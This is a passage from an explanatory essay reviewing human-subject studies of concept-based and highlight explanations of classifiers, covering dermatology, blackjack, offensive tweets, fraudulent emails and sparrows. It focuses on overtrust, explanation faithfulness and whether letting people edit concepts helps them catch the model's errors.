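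For the concept groups, the prediction in the last column is the scene with the highest score, whatever the participant chose. The column therefore measures how well people recognized the concepts more than what they believed about the model. The researchers also used only photographs on which the true concepts led to the model's answer, so someone who recognized every concept would have scored 100%. These photographs could not show whether people trusted a wrong explanation.

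When asked which length they preferred, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64.

The images that researchers use to make such an explanation also affect what people learn from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues labeled 123 neurons of one classifier twice, with the image collections ADE20K and Pascal, and 60 neurons got very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. They also explained whole classes by fitting a surrogate to the concepts marked in each collection. The most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind with ADE20K, but bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes with Pascal. For a hockey arena, one list included an ice rink and a scoreboard, and the other consisted of "plaything" and "road". A reader could therefore form two quite different ideas of how the same classifier works.

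### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested bottleneck models in two tasks where people made the final decision. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs and diagnosed each one as either melanoma (a skin cancer) or seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth). They saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change any score with a slider. Half the participants also saw maps of the image areas that had influenced the model. The model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly.

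Participants could change concepts if they chose, and seven of the 12 did, in 32 of the 120 cases. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 65.6% of those cases and in about 81% of the other 88. Furby and colleagues interpret the 81% as overtrust in a model that was 70% accurate. If the model was also right in 70% of those 88 cases, participants agreed with at least 37% of its errors ((0.81 − 0.70) / 0.30).

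That assumption may be wrong, because people probably changed concepts more often when the model looked mistaken. The model was wrong in about 36 of the 120 cases. At the extreme, all 32 cases with changes would be among these, and the model would have been right in 84 of the other 88 (95%). Agreement of 81% would then not be evidence of overtrust.

The totals for all 120 cases show that participants followed about half of the model's errors, and this estimate doesn't depend on who changed what. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 93 cases and were right in 94. There were only two possible diagnoses, so following a right answer added one to both totals, following an error added one only to the first, and rejecting an error added one only to the second. Because the totals are almost equal, participants must have followed about as many errors as they rejected. It is unclear how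 many of the participants' mistakes the model caused, because no group made diagnoses without it.

Changing concepts didn't clearly help. Participants who changed them were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but a sample of 12 is far too small to detect a modest difference. Most changes made the concept scores more accurate, but few improved the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis, which suggests that the model relied on different concepts than the participants did.

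The second task was blackjack, a card game in which the best move depends on the cards on the table. The 104 players, mostly university staff and students, played one game alone and 14 with a model that recommended moves. One model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. For each model, separate groups of 13 players saw one of four displays:

- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation and concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards
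- the same display with sliders for changing the concepts
- the sliders and maps of the influential image areas

Players who saw concepts without sliders agreed with the model more often than those who saw only the recommendation, and also played better. They chose the best move 91.0% of the time with the accurate model, compared with 84.6% for the recommendation alone. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was just significant (*p* = 0.042).

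The sliders raised agreement with the model without a significant gain in accuracy (*p* = 0.27). Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them. They agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had changed a concept, compared with 77.1% for all other moves. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions increased trust and could lead to overtrust.

However, the rise in agreement may not reflect trust. After a player changed a concept, the study counted agreement with either the original recommendation or a later one, which gave the player more chances to match. Agreement with the original recommendation alone was 76.7%, about the same as for other moves. Some players may also have changed the concepts until the model recommended the move they already preferred.

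With the accurate model, the larger problem was that people trusted it too little. Someone who followed every recommendation would have chosen the best move 98.9% of the time, well above the average for any group.

### Truthful and false explanations

Giving some people false explanations tests more directly whether faithfulness matters to them. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) did this with highlighted words rather than concepts. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's answers beside them. Some saw highlights on the four words that had influenced the classifier most, some on four random words, and some saw no highlights. The study recruited 327 people and kept 286 after checks for attention and completeness.

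The repeated judgments show overtrust directly, because the researchers could count how often someone abandoned a right answer for the classifier's wrong one:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Share of chances on which people switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | truthful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | truthful | 2.6 | 12% |
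| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% |

With the 97% classifier, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Truthful highlights seemed more harmful than random ones. This is plausible because a faithful explanation of a mistake can make the mistake more convincing.

These rates are very uncertain, though, because each participant saw only about one error from the 97% classifier, and each condition had only about 32 participants. With the 76% classifier, each participant saw three or four errors. The type of highlight hardly affected how often people followed those errors, but random highlights lowered the trust they reported. People had little trust in a third classifier, which was right only 3% of the time, whichever explanation they saw.

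More recent experiments have also used false explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three of them, in which people classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles. Incorrect explanations made people's answers worse in all three. In the architecture study, people also did worse afterward, when they worked without the AI.

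Those studies compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, but real explanations are often partly correct. Baer and colleagues therefore varied how much of an explanation was correct. They showed 200 people graphs of values over time, with highlights marking the part that had supposedly determined a simulated AI's answer. The highlights overlapped the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new graphs.

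People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct highlights, but they did no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small gains in faithfulness may therefore make little difference to what people understand, at least for highlights. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did well. Others predicted the answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a prediction test can miss a false belief about the reason. People's own ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so these ratings are a poor way to detect a misleading explanation.

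*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations by swapping some between cases, so that they described a different prediction from the one shown. People judged how large a model's error was. Their accuracy was 47.9% with the right explanation, 45.8% with one from another case and 45.0% with none, and these differences were not significant. Their average confidence was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81, in the same order. Compared with no explanation, the increase in confidence was clear for the right explanations and borderline for the swapped ones.

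### Emails and sparrows

The experiments with false highlights and texts don't show what happens when a bottleneck model reports the wrong concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with far more participants than Furby and colleagues had. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of six concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two sparrow species apart, with the help of six concepts such as "striped chest".

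Participants worked in one of four conditions: without the model, with its answer only, with its answer and concepts, or with concepts they could switch on and off. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. Each task had only two possible answers, so anyone who got either of those two items wrong gave the same answer as the model.

People's overall accuracy on emails was 76% without the model, 81% with its answer and 83% with either kind of concept display. The concepts seem to have reduced overtrust. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer (*p* = 0.047).

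The sparrow results were different:

| What participants saw | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures can be calculated from the other two columns because the model was right about exactly eight of every ten birds. They could be off by almost five percentage points because the published percentages are rounded.

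Concepts improved overall accuracy on the sparrows because people accepted more of the model's right answers, not because they caught more of its mistakes. When the model was wrong, every group with the model seems to have done worse than the group without it, although none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an earlier set of experiments with more than 1,500 people, found the same pattern. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net gain was minimal.

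The comparison with the group that had no model is also less reliable than the others. In the sparrow study, 130 people in that group failed attention checks, compared with nine in the group with editable concepts, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed.

Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups with the model in either study, so a questionnaire would not have detected most of this.

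False concepts can also make people reject a right answer. Bogani and colleagues looked at sparrows that the model had identified correctly despite getting up to two concepts wrong. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject the model's answer more often, while people who could edit them did not. The two trends differed significantly (*p* = 0.042), but neither was significant on its own, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

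### Whether interaction reduces overtrust

Rong and colleagues report in their survey that interactive models have positive effects on the outcomes they reviewed. The evidence that interaction reduces overtrust in bottleneck models is weaker. Among the sparrow participants, those who could edit the concepts were right about 60% of the birds that the model got wrong, and those who couldn't were right about 50%, but this difference wasn't significant.

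Participants used the feature sensibly, changing 33% of the sparrow concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. They were right on 88% of the birds for which they had changed a concept, compared with 79% of the others. For emails, where people may disagree about whether a message creates "time pressure", changing concepts made no difference to accuracy.

Differences between the two models may also explain why changing concepts helped with sparrows but not with skin diagnoses. The sparrow model's label predictor identified all 59 test birds correctly when given the true concepts, so someone who fixed every mistaken concept would usually get the right species. The changes to the skin model's concepts rarely altered its diagnosis.

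About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow results, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (*p* = 0.049). After this exclusion, the groups are no longer randomly assigned, and the people who edited concepts may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues argue that carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion didn't improve the email results. But carefulness may matter more for sparrows, since a closer look at the picture can settle whether a chest is striped. Even the people who edited concepts were right in only 65% of the cases the model got wrong, which is no better than the estimated accuracy of people without a model.

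### Warnings and stated completeness

Everyone who used the model in these two studies read a warning that it could make mistakes and that blindly trusting it could lower their accuracy. People still followed 40% to 50% of its errors on sparrows. The warning may have reduced overtrust, but testing that would require a comparison group that didn't see it.

Warnings about particular weaknesses have better support. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) told people which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. Accuracy improved overall, but people weren't consistently better at fixing the errors they had read about. The more consistent effect was that they relied on the AI more in all other cases. That helps if the list of weaknesses is complete, but it could make people trust the AI too much if the list leaves some out.

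The natural warning to attach to a labeled-unit explanation is a statement of how much it leaves out, but none of these experiments tested whether such a statement reduces overtrust. Ramaswamy and colleagues came closest. They showed participants what percentage of the model's predictions each length of explanation accounted for, but asked only which explanation they preferred. Some participants chose the most accurate explanation, while others accepted slightly lower accuracy for a shorter list. People evidently pay attention to such figures, but the study doesn't show that they would question a decision because of them.

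A direct test could use the bedroom classifier. One group of people would see the contributions of the bed, lamp and painting units, and another would also see the line "all other units: 4.0 points". The classifier would need to get some of the photographs wrong because of an unnamed unit, such as the one that responds to a watermark. If the extra line helps, the second group should accept fewer of those wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.
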